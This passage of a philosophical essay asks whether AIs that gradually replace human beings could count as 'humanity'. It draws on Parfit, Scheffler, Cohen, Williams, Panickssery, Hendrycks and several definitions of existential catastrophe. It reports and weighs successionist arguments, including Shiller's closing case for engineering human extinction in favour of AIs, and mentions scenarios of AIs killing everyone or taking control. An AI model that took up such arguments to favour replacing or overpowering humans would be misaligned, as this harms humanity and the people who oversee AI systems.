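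Parfit also had to explain why it doesn't matter that the man on Earth lives for a few more days that the Replica will never remember. He compared this to taking certain sleeping pills, which leave people awake for an hour but erase their memory of the second half. Parfit had taken such pills, and once found a letter under his razor that he had written to himself during a lost half-hour. He was on a branch line while he wrote it, since the man who woke up the next morning would not remember that time. Yet people who take these pills don't think they are about to die. Parfit accepted that a long overlap would make a difference. If the Replica had already spent forty years living his own life, Parfit's relation to him would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

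### Dread and unfinished work

In *A Response*, Parfit distinguished two kinds of concern for our own future. Direct concern includes our dread of pain and death. Derivative concern comes from caring about other things, as when someone wants to stay active so she can achieve her ambitions and protect the people she loves. He thought becoming a reductionist might reduce direct concern but would leave derivative concern unchanged.

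In the Branch-Line Case, the Replica can take care of nearly everything that derivative concern is about. He will raise the children and write the last chapters. But the man on Earth may still be terrified, because he will soon lose consciousness forever.

Parfit claimed that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. He answered the terror by arguing that ordinary survival is then no better than being destroyed and replicated. The man on Earth fears that nobody on Mars will be him in some specially intimate way, but if there is no further fact about identity, nobody who wakes up in his bed tomorrow will be him in that way either. He wouldn't fearfully anticipate a pain that his Replica would feel after his death, and he is no more closely related to himself tomorrow than to that Replica.

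Thinking this way changed how Parfit felt about dying. He wrote that his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he was moving faster every year, with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He could now think of his death as the fact that no later experiences would be connected in certain ways to his present ones, and that seemed less bad to him than the thought that he would be dead.

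The effect didn't last. When he forgot the arguments, his belief in the further fact came back, and he had to convince himself again. He admitted that if he were standing in the cubicle, he might lose his nerve and pay the higher fare for a spaceship. He compared this to being afraid when he looked down from a skyscraper window, even though he knew he was in no danger.

This comparison helps only someone who already accepts Parfit's arguments. At the window we have other evidence that we are safe, such as the strength of the glass and the many visitors who have stood there safely. The smiling travellers who step out on Mars don't give us such evidence, because they would smile whether or not the people who pressed the button had survived. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought he was essentially his brain, and that the survival of a replica would not be as good as his own. Someone who agrees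 with Nagel fears pressing the button because of what they believe, whereas someone with vertigo is afraid despite believing they are safe. So the dread of death remains a serious obstacle to Parfit's view of persons.

### Nobody to do the dreading

A person can anticipate tomorrow's pain, but humanity has no single stream of experience, so it has no future experience of its own to anticipate. Anticipation therefore isn't an obstacle to taking the same view of humanity as of a person.

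We can see this in an elderly woman at stage 4 of the five-stage case, when three-quarters of the population are AIs. She is afraid of dying, as an elderly woman might have been at stage 1. She may also feel dread when she pictures the streets after the last human being has gone. But she is imagining them as a human spectator would see them, and there won't be one. Her distress is real and may be entirely reasonable, but she isn't anticipating an experience that humanity will have.

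This removes the objection that we can't believe humanity's survival is an empty question because we can't believe it about our own. Anticipation makes it so hard to believe about ourselves. But people care about many things that have no point of view. A botanist can want a forest to survive without supposing that the forest fears being cut down. Concern for humanity looks much more like this, or like Parfit's derivative concern, which he said reductionism doesn't undermine. So the objection changes from "this would be like my own death" to "I am attached to this and don't want to lose it", and Parfit's arguments about teletransportation don't address that.

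Someone might try to answer it by applying his reversal to humanity. Humanity's members are always being replaced, and no further fact joins one generation to the next. If humanity's survival has never involved more than this, perhaps it is no better than being succeeded by AIs.

But teletransportation changes only the cause of the links between a person today and a person tomorrow, not the links themselves. The equivalent for humanity would be all eight billion of us stepping into scanners and eight billion Replicas stepping out, with the same marriages and quarrels. By stage 5, however, many languages and most institutions have gone, and none of the AIs was born to human parents. The reversal implies that we lose nothing by lacking a further fact that we never had, but it gives us no reason to be indifferent to the loss of languages, institutions and human parentage.

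### If nobody came after us

*Death and the Afterlife* (2013), by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, is the best-known attempt to find out how much we depend on future people. By "afterlife" he meant the lives of other people after we have died. He asked readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death.

Scheffler thought this news would do more than sadden us. A researcher who never expected a cure for cancer in her lifetime might no longer see the point of looking for one. People might lose confidence in the value of scholarship, politics or having children, even though the disaster wouldn't shorten their own lives.

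In this doomsday scenario, some of the dismay is grief for friends and children who will die young. Scheffler removed that grief with a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but humanity will disappear when the people now alive have died. He expected apathy and despair here too. He concluded that, in some respects, the existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival, since knowing that we will die doesn't usually stop us from thinking our work worthwhile.

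These were conjectures about how people would react, and Scheffler didn't claim to have tested them. Some people might go on playing music, looking after their friends and relieving pain much as before. But he is probably right that much of what we do makes sense to us as part of something longer than a single life.

AIs could be part of it too. Suppose that in the infertile world, engineers build AIs that will carry on after the last human dies. The cancer researcher may be no better off, because her aim was to cure people and the AIs don't get cancer. A mathematician may recover completely if the AIs will understand her proofs and build on them. A couple who had looked forward to grandchildren will not recover. A novelist may want to know whether anyone who reads his books will feel anything.

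They all need to know what the AIs will do, understand and feel, and how the AIs will be connected with them, but none of them needs to ask whether the AIs are humanity. If the mathematician learned that philosophers had decided against calling these AIs humanity, she would have no reason to stop her work.

In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler added that many of us care about the survival of humanity for its own sake. This concern is harder to break down into concern for particular projects. Someone may say that they love humanity itself, and that they would grieve for it even if AIs finished every project humans had begun.

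### Keeping what we have

The left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended an attitude of this kind in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who would destroy a fine statue whenever he could have a slightly finer one values the beauty in statues, but doesn't really value the statues themselves.

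Cohen described two ways of caring about a particular thing. We may value it as the particular valuable thing it is, as people value an old building, or because of its place in our own lives. For example, he had used the same eraser for decades and didn't want another one, although he knew that nobody else had any reason to prize it. He didn't think either kind of preference had to override everything else, so a big enough improvement could justify a replacement.

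Parfit conceded that it may not be irrational to prefer that the person on Mars have his present brain and body, just as someone may want to keep her wedding ring instead of an identical new one. But he thought it would be irrational to care about this a great deal. Cohen gives a reason to doubt that such preferences must be mild. Many people would pay a lot, or run some risk, to save a family house from demolition even if the developer offered them an exact copy.

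Of the usual reasons for wanting humanity to continue, Cohen's comes closest to a concern for numerical identity, because no copy or improvement can replace the original. But to apply it to the AI successors, we have to say which particular thing we want to keep. One candidate is the biological species, which is gone by stage 5. Another is spoken Welsh, which may have survived. A third is the long succession of people who have learned from one another since before there was writing. The AIs may have joined that succession, or they may only be repeating what they found in its records.

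At stage 5, someone with Cohen's attitude could mourn the last human being and the languages that have died out, and be glad that the other languages are still in use. She could reasonably oppose the process while there was still time, even if she expected the AIs to be wiser and happier than we are. She can do all this without deciding whether the AIs are humanity. If she can't decide what she is attached to, being told whether they are humanity won't help her, because she would first have to know whether "humanity" meant the species, the culture or something else.

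### Loyalty

Bernard Williams defended partiality towards human beings more bluntly. Critics of our treatment of animals, Peter Singer above all, say that preferring members of our own species is a prejudice like racism. In *The Human Prejudice*, published in 2006 after his death, Williams rejected this comparison. Racists usually feel they have to claim something else about the people they despise, such as that they are stupid or dishonest. But for most of us, "she is a human being" is already a reason to help someone. Williams thought this was so even if human beings aren't important to the universe, because they are important to us and we are the ones who have to decide what to do.

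Williams imagined that benevolent, fair-minded and well-informed aliens arrive, study human history and conclude that nothing in this part of the universe will improve until they have removed us. A human might examine their reasoning, find no mistake in it and offer to help them. Williams thought the right question to ask this person is which side she is on.

Whether or not he was right, his case differs from the five-stage one. In his case it is clear who the aliens are, because they came from elsewhere, have no part in our history, and intend to get rid of people who want to stay. In the five-stage case nobody removes anyone, and at stage 3 a human resident may have grown up with AI neighbours and worked beside them all her life. A duty to stand by her own side doesn't settle whether her neighbours are part of it.

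Williams could answer that he meant loyalty to the species, which doesn't include the neighbours. A loyal human at stage 3 might then try to persuade people to have more children. Her reason would be a fact about descent that any record of the case would include, and she could grant a neighbour's claim that the AIs are "humanity" in some wider sense without changing her plans. Another human, who feels loyal to everyone who shares her town and its history, also relies on facts in the record. The two women are loyal to different groups, and both can know exactly who belongs to each.

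If being on our own side is enough to justify preferring humanity, AIs can justify preferring their own kind in the same way. The two groups may still find fair terms for living together, but neither can use its own loyalty to show the other who should inherit the Earth.

### Chimpanzees and llamas

Successionism is the view that we should accept, or even welcome, the replacement of humanity by AIs that are better than we are. In her 2025 essay *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological human beings. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits. She wouldn't have her relatives sterilised or killed to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She thinks successionists are wrong to deny that this preference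 counts at all.

The family example is persuasive partly because it involves killing and sterilising, which would be wrong no matter who replaced the family. Suppose instead that her relatives simply had no more children, and that some delightful strangers moved into their houses and took their surname. She would probably still feel that her family had ended, and the strangers' having its name wouldn't console her.

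We learn more about the attachment from Panickssery's exceptions than from her objection. She would accept a very gradual improvement of human beings, as long as each generation came from the one before and endorsed the change, and nobody was replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to humans evolving from chimpanzees. It would have been quite different if the chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet.

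She thinks she might even accept descendants who came out of a computer, if engineers could upload her family without error and run their lives and evolution at enormous speed. But the simulation would have to include every intermediate life in full, because she values her children for themselves and not for the grandchildren they might produce. She is unsure whether she would agree to edit her own genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, but thinks she might if she could reflect on each step.

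So Panickssery wants to preserve descent and endorsement, and to avoid any moment of replacement. An observer who knew all the facts about continuity would know which of these conditions held. By her standards, the AIs at stage 5 are like the llamas, because although they arrive slowly, they don't descend from humans the way children do. If engineers had instead produced the AIs by changing human families a little in each generation, she might have welcomed them, even if their circuits and thoughts were the same.

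One reader objected that biology had also given him a strong wish to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to overcome it. The objection is fair, since explaining where a preference came from doesn't justify it. But people usually still prefer their own family after reflecting on it, while most people who think calmly about revenge want less of it. In her replies, Panickssery expected that most people want their own descendants to exist and can therefore work together to prevent humanity's end. She didn't claim that anyone else ought to prefer her relatives.

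Even if every generation endorses the next, the first might have been horrified by the last. Psychological continuity has the same limit, since it can link very different selves. Anyone who cares what the distant successors will be like, and not only how they came to exist, needs to ask how much they will have kept from the first generation.

### Concern in proportion

Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that this is how we should decide what to care about. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and he developed the theory for AIs, which engineers can copy, pause and merge, before extending it to human beings. He treats an individual's identity as a pattern of information that other individuals carry to different degrees. To evaluate an outcome, an agent takes each individual's wellbeing, multiplies it by that individual's connectedness to the agent's own pattern, and adds up the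 results:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here *w* is wellbeing and *c* is connectedness, which runs from 0 to 1. An egoist gives herself 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right values of *c* lie in between, and that a parent who saves her own child from a fire before two strangers is recognising how far she herself extends.

To measure connectedness, he divides the pattern into independent pieces and splits the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. Suppose my pattern has a hundred equal pieces. Only a friend and I carry ten of them, such as memories of a journey we made together, and only I carry the other ninety. We each get half the credit for those ten, so my friend's connectedness to my pattern is 5 in 100, or 0.05, and mine is 0.95. Pieces that millions of people carry, such as knowledge of basic arithmetic, add almost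 nothing to anyone's connectedness.

The formula leads to nearly the same conclusion about the Branch-Line Case as Parfit reached. Suppose the man on Earth acquires one new piece in his last few days, and his Replica has the other ninety-nine. While both are alive, they share the credit for those ninety-nine. When the man on Earth dies, the Replica gets all of it, and the Replica's connectedness rises to 0.99. If the two were equally well off, the man's death lowers the total by about 1 per cent. Hendrycks makes the same point with books. If a thousand copies of *Hamlet* are left in the world, shredding them is a catastrophe for culture only when the last one is destroyed.

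Hendrycks thinks Eigenism weighs against AI succession, even though it allows AIs to carry our pattern and treats what they are made of as unimportant. In his view, a community has a pattern too, made up of its laws, memories, mutual trust and local history, and its officials ought to look after the individuals who carry it. A mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that feels ecstasy, however intense, because the machine has no part in the life of the city. Flooding the world with AIs who share almost none of our history would be a similar betrayal. He wants AIs to enter society slowly, through particular roles and long relationships, and to have no significant autonomy until they have done so.

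The number of successors can't change this verdict. Individuals who carry the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it, and their shares never add up to more than the whole piece. A hundred trillion AIs who together carry a tenth of our pattern have a total connectedness of 0.1, the same as one AI who carries that tenth alone.

But wellbeing can change it. Suppose that human beings carry all of their community's pattern and have a wellbeing of 10 each, while the AIs who replace them carry 60 per cent of the pattern and have a wellbeing of 20 each. Weighted by the share of the pattern carried, wellbeing is 10 for the humans and 12 for the AIs, so at any given time the AIs' world is better by the community's own standard. Hendrycks accepts similar trades within a life. He says that a person may rationally give up some connectedness to her future self for a large enough gain in flourishing.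 Applied to a community, the same reasoning would favour replacement by AIs who remembered enough of us and were happy enough. Panickssery would refuse this, as she would refuse to exchange her children for happier ones who knew the family stories.

The measure is also odd. A newborn baby carries none of her parents' memories and has no values yet, but they don't love her less than they love an old friend. If a man's wife develops dementia, she remembers less and less of their life together, and he may care for her more devotedly than before. Hendrycks can say that he is measuring reasons, not feelings, but most people would think the husband was responding to a very good reason, which is that she is the woman he married.

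The husband is attached to an individual who is still there when much of the pattern has gone, but there is no such individual in the case of humanity. By stage 5, every human anyone was ever attached to is dead, as they would have been even if people had gone on having children. Only kinds of link, such as descent, memory, language and shared work, can survive from one age to another. Hendrycks may be wrong to weigh them by counting information, but concern for humanity over centuries has to be concern for links like these, which come in degrees.

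He leaves open whether all information should count or only psychological contents. If human genes count, the death of the last human being is like shredding the last copy of *Hamlet*. A genome stored on a disc wouldn't make up for it, because the disc has no wellbeing to multiply. If only memories and values count, an AI who grew up in a human family might carry as much of the pattern as a human child does. Neither the formula nor a complete history of the succession determines which information should count. People have to decide which links they care about, and they may decide differently.

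## Who would have to decide what counts as humanity, and on what grounds?

Suppose that at stage 1 of the five-stage case, governments set up a fund "for the benefit of humanity". At stage 3, when half the population are AIs, some of the AIs apply for money. The trustees may know every continuity fact and agree that the question of who belongs to humanity is empty, but they still have to decide whether to pay the AIs.

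Parfit described a legal rule about the price of an audio system's new components. He added that a similar rule for people might be that someone continues to exist as long as surgeons replace less than half of his body. People would decide on both rules rather than discover them.

Some grounds for a decision are still better than others. An insurer who covers an audio system against breakdown has reason to ask how many of the old, worn components remain, while a tax office may care only about the price. The trustees could likewise ask what the governments wanted the fund to do. If it pays for research into human diseases, they have a good reason to turn the AIs away, but they may have none if it pays for teaching ancient languages. They don't have to give "humanity" the same meaning in both cases.

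### Definitions already in use

People who study existential risks, or threats to humanity's whole future, have already made decisions of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk existential if it could end "Earth-originating intelligent life" too early or permanently destroy most of its chances of developing in desirable ways. He used "humanity" for the same broad category. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his explanation that we have no grounds for thinking the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. He thought it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with people like us.

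Bostrom's reason concerns people who evolve or modify themselves, but his definition covers all "Earth-originating intelligent life". That would include octopuses that built a civilisation millions of years after every human had died, and an AI that had killed everyone. Bostrom could still call the killing an existential catastrophe, but he would have to argue that the AI's future was not desirable.

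In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another philosopher, used "humanity" to mean human beings, because they are the only creatures we know of who respond to moral reasons. He added that if we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word should cover them too. This excludes the octopuses, since we didn't give rise to them, but it may include AIs.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compared definitions by their usefulness. She rejected "the extinction of the human species" partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever we do, if only because the universe will run down, so only a premature extinction could be a catastrophe in a sense that matters for decisions. She also argued that being replaced by AIs or another species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, as long as they had the intelligence and sentience that make humans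 special. Her best definition in terms of extinction was the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

She thought even this left out disasters that might be about as bad, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. So she also considered defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She meant the value the world would lose if humanity died out immediately but painlessly.

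A definition of existential catastrophe based on the value of humanity's future still requires deciding who belongs to humanity. Suppose that at stage 3 a computer virus destroys all four billion AIs. They would have lived well whether or not any human beings were alive, and the human beings manage just as well without them. If "humanity" means human beings, the AIs' happiness was never part of the value of humanity's future, because it didn't depend on human survival, so the virus would not be an existential catastrophe. If the AIs belong to humanity, it probably would be.

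Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use "existential risk" in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) to mean the risk that humanity does not survive. According to Sauchelli, they count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as ways of not surviving. He complains that writers on existential risk rarely specify what they mean by "humanity" or "us". These writers need a definition broad enough to include some of our descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AIs.

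### Human bodies

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, begins with the dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings. She thinks this misses what people fear. A disaster might leave one man and one woman who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. A virus might destroy everyone's ability to reason, so that nobody could use complex language or make art. Or everyone might live a wretched life under a worldwide tyranny. She doubts that humanity survives in these cases, even though *Homo sapiens* does.

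If we instead defined humanity by what human beings can do and have achieved, conscious AIs or uploads might carry humanity on after the last human being had died. Finneron-Burns rejects that conclusion, so she defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". Following Bernard Williams, she defends including bodies on the grounds that it matters to us, if not to the universe, that human beings write the music and make the discoveries.

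Sauchelli objects that we would need a strong enough reason why this kinship should matter to us before we let it guide our choice of policies. This is a fair objection to a definition meant for everyone, since "it matters to us" gives no reason to someone to whom it doesn't matter. Finneron-Burns could look for a reason in the attachments that Cohen and Panickssery described, to a particular valuable thing or to one's own descendants. But a woman attached to her grandchildren wants them to live whether or not they contribute to science.

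Including flourishing in the definition also has an odd result. Suppose a tyranny makes everyone wretched for a century before their grandchildren overthrow it. On Finneron-Burns's definition, humanity died out and came back. It seems more natural to say humanity lived through a terrible century. She may be right that a permanently wretched future would be no better than extinction, but we can think so without saying that humanity would have ended.

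The table applies all five definitions to the population at stage 5, when only AIs are left.

| Definition | Verdict at stage 5 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: Earth-originating intelligent life | Humanity continues, if machines count as life | Whether they do, and whether the AIs' future is a desirable one |
| Ord: human beings and any new moral agents we give rise to | Humanity continues, if the AIs are moral agents | Whether they respond to moral reasons or only imitate people who do |
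| Greaves: Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | No catastrophic extinction, if the AIs are sentient | Whether they are sentient |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne: no extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | None, until someone defines "humanity" | Whether AIs belong to it, and who is in control |
| Finneron-Burns: human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Humanity has ended | Nothing |

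Greaves allows that even a takeover by AIs that feel nothing might not be a catastrophe if they later created many other beings who lived well. Her verdict and Ord's depend on what the AIs are like, so research could change both, but no discovery about the AIs' minds would change Finneron-Burns's.

### Two copies and one job

Shkrob shows that the trustees can't always avoid a choice by writing a rule based only on the recorded links between earlier and later individuals.

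Suppose the fund's manager is an AI, and engineers replace it with two exact copies, only one of which can have the job. A record lists where each copy came from and which of the manager's traits it kept. The entries for the two copies match, so swapping the copies throughout the record wouldn't change its structure. Shkrob proves that any rule based only on that structure must recognise both copies or neither, so it can't determine which one gets the job.

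He gives an example from algebra. We can factor *x*² + 1 only if we allow complex numbers, which give (*x* − *i*)(*x* + *i*), so −1 has two square roots, *i* and −*i*. If we swap them everywhere, every equation between real numbers stays the same. The real numbers give us no way to single out one of them as "the" square root of −1, so mathematicians have to choose.

The trustees have several ways to break the tie. They could record more detail, and might find that one copy keeps a trait under some later change while the other loses it. They could adopt an outside rule, such as giving the job to the copy named in a certain launch document. Or they could change the question, perhaps by considering only one candidate. Shkrob points out that recording more detail doesn't justify the choice, because someone still has to decide that the extra detail should count.

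The result is narrow. Shkrob says it follows directly from his definition of a structural rule. It requires an exact symmetry that extends to whatever the record includes about the copies' later histories, so whether the symmetry exists depends on how much people chose to record as well as on what the copies are like. The trustees would also have no problem if the two copies could share the job.

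It therefore doesn't apply to most disputes at stage 3. A human baby and a new AI are not interchangeable in any reasonable record, since a woman gave birth to one and engineers built the other. A rule that admits only the baby can rest entirely on that difference, but as with the copies, someone has to decide that the difference should count. The symmetry result would apply more directly if two identical fleets of AIs left for identical planets and each claimed to be humanity's only heir.

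### Arguing about a word

Bostrom and Finneron-Burns could agree about everything that happens at stage 5 and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have argued that two people can really disagree even when each is right in their own sense of a word, because each may be pressing for a particular way to use it. They call such a dispute a metalinguistic negotiation.

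The outcome of the dispute over "humanity" could affect what people do. Finneron-Burns concludes that efforts to prevent existential catastrophe should concentrate on preserving human beings, their abilities and their flourishing. She contrasts this with Bostrom's interest in transhumanism and technological maturity, so the two would spend money on different things.

They could each invent a new term, but then they would lose the influence of the old one. Parfit thought it a mistake to give a word such as "kill" so much weight. But if other people do, anyone who wants to persuade them has a practical reason to care how they use the word. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is the wrong word for catastrophes that humanity survives, but she keeps the word because other researchers use it.

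Giving up the word "humanity" can also show whether a dispute is about what to do. Suppose a council at stage 3 is debating whether "the future of humanity" calls for more human children or more AIs. If the members stop using the phrase and still disagree about which to fund, their disagreement is practical and they can start giving reasons. If they would all spend the money the same way, they were only arguing about a label.

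Critch and Krueger (2020) reasoned similarly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a review of technical research that might help prevent AI from causing human extinction. They asked whether humanity would be extinct if only computer emulations of human minds remained, and left the question open because they suspected the answer would make little difference to most existing approaches. This is sensible for an engineer trying to stop a machine from killing people. But they added that the answer could become important later. It would matter if people were slowly dying out and AIs were replacing them, because a government that had promised to prevent humanity's extinction might have to encourage births under one definition and do nothing under another.

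### Policies hidden in definitions

A critic writing in Salon (2023) complained that when some enthusiasts for advanced AI warn of "human extinction", they don't mean what most people mean, which is that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, found both kinds of definition in the literature. Whether a species has died out is an objective matter, but the essay calls Bostrom's definition "thoroughly normative". To apply it, someone has to judge which future developments are desirable.

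Suppose a parliament votes to spend heavily on preventing humanity's extinction, and most of its members are thinking of their grandchildren. The officials who carry out the plan adopt Bostrom's definition and conclude that a falling birth rate is no threat, because AIs will carry on. The government has then made it policy to accept AIs replacing human beings, though nobody has argued that this is acceptable.

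Finneron-Burns's definition could have the opposite effect. Officials who adopted it would have to treat even a peaceful, voluntary succession as the extinction they had promised to prevent, though nobody had shown it would be bad. A definition can also make a forecast misleading. If an expert who follows Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne says there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity won't survive, her figure may include futures in which everyone is alive but AIs are in charge.

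The parliament could avoid much of this by naming what it wants to protect. One law might aim to keep human beings in existence, and another to protect any being that can suffer. Officials then couldn't change either policy by redefining "humanity". Legislators can't foresee every case, so they will sometimes need broad words. Officials who interpret those words can at least publish the definition they use and defend its consequences separately.

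### Who would have a say

If the people alive at stage 1 fix a definition permanently, AIs at stage 3 can object that nobody consulted them. But if everyone waits until stage 3 and then holds a vote of all humanity, the organisers must know whether AIs belong to humanity before they can decide who may vote. Shkrob's framework doesn't solve this problem, because he leaves the governing process to determine who may contest the record.

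The organisers could avoid the circle by consulting everyone with interests at stake, whether or not they count as humanity. They would still need to find out which AIs have interests and to guard against fraud, since a company that could copy its AIs could double their votes. By stage 5, no humans would be left to object if the AIs decided to call themselves humanity, so people who want a say would have to claim it before then.

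## Can AI succession be judged by the value of the outcome alone?

If the question of whether AI successors would be humanity is empty, it may seem sensible to ask only how good their world would be. On this view, it doesn't matter who inherits the Earth, as long as they live well.

Even if nothing depends on whether AI successors are humanity, it may still matter how they are related to us: who brought them up, whose work they carry on, and whether they took our place by force. A man may have no opinion on whether his stepdaughter is "really" family and still care more about her than about a stranger's child, because he taught her to read. An argument from the emptiness of the question to a purely impartial standard therefore also has to show that such facts don't count.

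Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that identity over time is a less deep fact than we suppose, and that this makes it more plausible to care more about the quality of experiences and less about whose they are. He found himself less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about the lives of others. Applied to AI succession, this attitude would favour whoever had the best experiences.

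### Caring without a deep fact

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a review of Parfit's book, Robert Adams (1989) rejects the inference. People don't love themselves or their children because they hold a theory about identity, so refuting the theory doesn't take away any of their reasons. He cites the philosopher Susan Wolf, who accepted reductionism and found that she cared about persons as much as before. Parfit could reply that she hadn't reflected enough, but Adams points out that anyone can say that about an opponent's intuitions.

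Wolf also gave the example of a small child, who has few psychological connections to the adult she will become. If concern had to depend on such connections, her parents would have little reason to make her unhappy tonight for the sake of the woman she will be at forty. But parents treat a child's whole life as a project, and the child learns to do the same. Later, this lets her marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage or begin a book that will take twenty years. Adams thinks that caring about identity makes sense because practices like these depend on it, and that these practices work just as well if reductionism is true.

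His point about nations applies more directly to humanity. He notes that nearly all of us are reductionists about nations, yet most of us think a nation can be guilty or deserve compensation. So we already give moral weight to a collective's history without believing in a further fact about the collective. Parfit could reply that a nation's guilt depends on what certain officials did and what later citizens inherited from them. But then the moral weight depends on relations between people, which a sum of wellbeing would ignore.

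Adams suggests that we think of humanity's future as a vast project, or a network of overlapping ones. It includes the search for knowledge, the hope of a more just society, artistic traditions, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. On his view, we have reason to support whatever helps these projects. He thinks "quality of life" is too abstract a measure because it focuses on particular moments and leaves out how people got there. He adds that we owe the project some loyalty, and that visitors from another planet who understood it would owe it respect, but he leaves the defence of this duty for elsewhere.

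By this standard, AIs could carry on our science while the hope of grandchildren went unfulfilled. A happier world with no connection to ours would not continue the project at all. An impartial critic will object that a project is worth continuing only if it benefits someone. Adams can agree and still deny that doing as much good is enough to make another project an adequate replacement.

Steuwer (2020) argues in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* that someone can accept all that Parfit said about identity and self-interest and still resist his moral conclusion. A person may reasonably accept a painful operation to avoid worse pain next year. Utilitarians allow the same kind of trade between people, so a large gain to one person can justify a loss to another. A common objection is that people are separate, and the person who loses gets nothing back. Parfit thought this objection was weaker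 if the parts of a single life are less united than we suppose. But someone could instead conclude that we should be fairer to our own later selves, rather than less fair to other people. Steuwer's main reply, though, is that psychological continuity holds a whole life together even when connectedness has faded.

He also distinguishes caring whether a change happens from caring about someone after it has happened. Parents may badly want their children to be successful, but they don't stop loving a child who fails. Similarly, people at stage 1 of the five-stage case could have good reasons to prevent the succession, and people at stage 3 could have equally good reasons to treat their AI neighbours well.

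### Peace and two wars

The value of the outcome can still be important, and Parfit cared about it intensely. In *Reasons and Persons* he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

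With eight billion people alive, a war that killed 99% of them would leave 80 million survivors, whose descendants might rebuild everything, whereas a war that killed everyone would leave no one to rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so the second war could prevent nearly all the history that people might have had. Parfit thought this should trouble both those who want as much happiness as possible and those who care most about science, art and moral progress.

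Parfit returned to the subject at the end of the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). He wrote that what now matters most is how we respond to the risks to humanity's survival, and he hoped that "future humans, or supra-humans" would achieve great goods that we cannot yet imagine. "Supra-humans" could include beings very unlike us, perhaps even AIs, though he did not say that AIs would be good enough. His fear of extinction is consistent with what he said about empty questions, because he feared losing those achievements and good lives.

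### Three views of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, just as dying differs from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it involved suffering or early deaths. Beyond that, views differ, and Torres sorts them into three groups.

On an equivalence view, human extinction can be bad only because of how it happens. A catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the most victims, but the absence of people afterwards would not make it any worse. If humanity died out because everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.

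On a further-loss view, the state of extinction is also bad because of what the world would lack. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion more people could live if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population. Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness would count the absence of those lives as an enormous loss. Others would regret the end of art and laughter, or the loss of the only creatures known to act for moral reasons. Günther Anders, a twentieth-century philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons, feared that the dead would die a second time because nobody would be left to remember them.

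Pro-extinctionists think the state of human extinction would be better than our continued existence. Some think life contains too much suffering, and others think humans do too much damage to the rest of nature. Most oppose killing anyone. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, would accept extinction only if it happened because people stopped having children.

These views give different verdicts on AI succession:

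| View | People dwindle peacefully and happy AIs succeed them | AIs that feel nothing kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Nothing bad has happened | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths |
| Further-loss | Depends on whether the AIs supply what would otherwise be lost | Terrible, and the loss of the future may be far worse than the deaths |
| Pro-extinctionist | May be good, unless the AIs suffer or damage nature as we did | The killing is terrible, but the world afterwards is better than before |

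The further-loss verdict depends most on what the AIs are like. If the loss is of happiness, happy AIs can make up for it, but if it is of human laughter, perhaps they can't. AIs who teach their pupils about ancient Egypt might spare the dead what Anders calls a second death. But if those AIs feel nothing, it is unclear whether they remember the dead or only store information about them.

### The case for replacing ourselves

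Most people who discuss AI successors ask whether we could tolerate them. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, written some years before he worked on the Digital Consciousness Model, argues that we should bring them about:

1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. In the not-too-distant future, we will plausibly be able to create artificial creatures with any physical and psychological traits we choose.
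3. Replacing our species with creatures whose lives are better may be one way to provide a significantly better world.
4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

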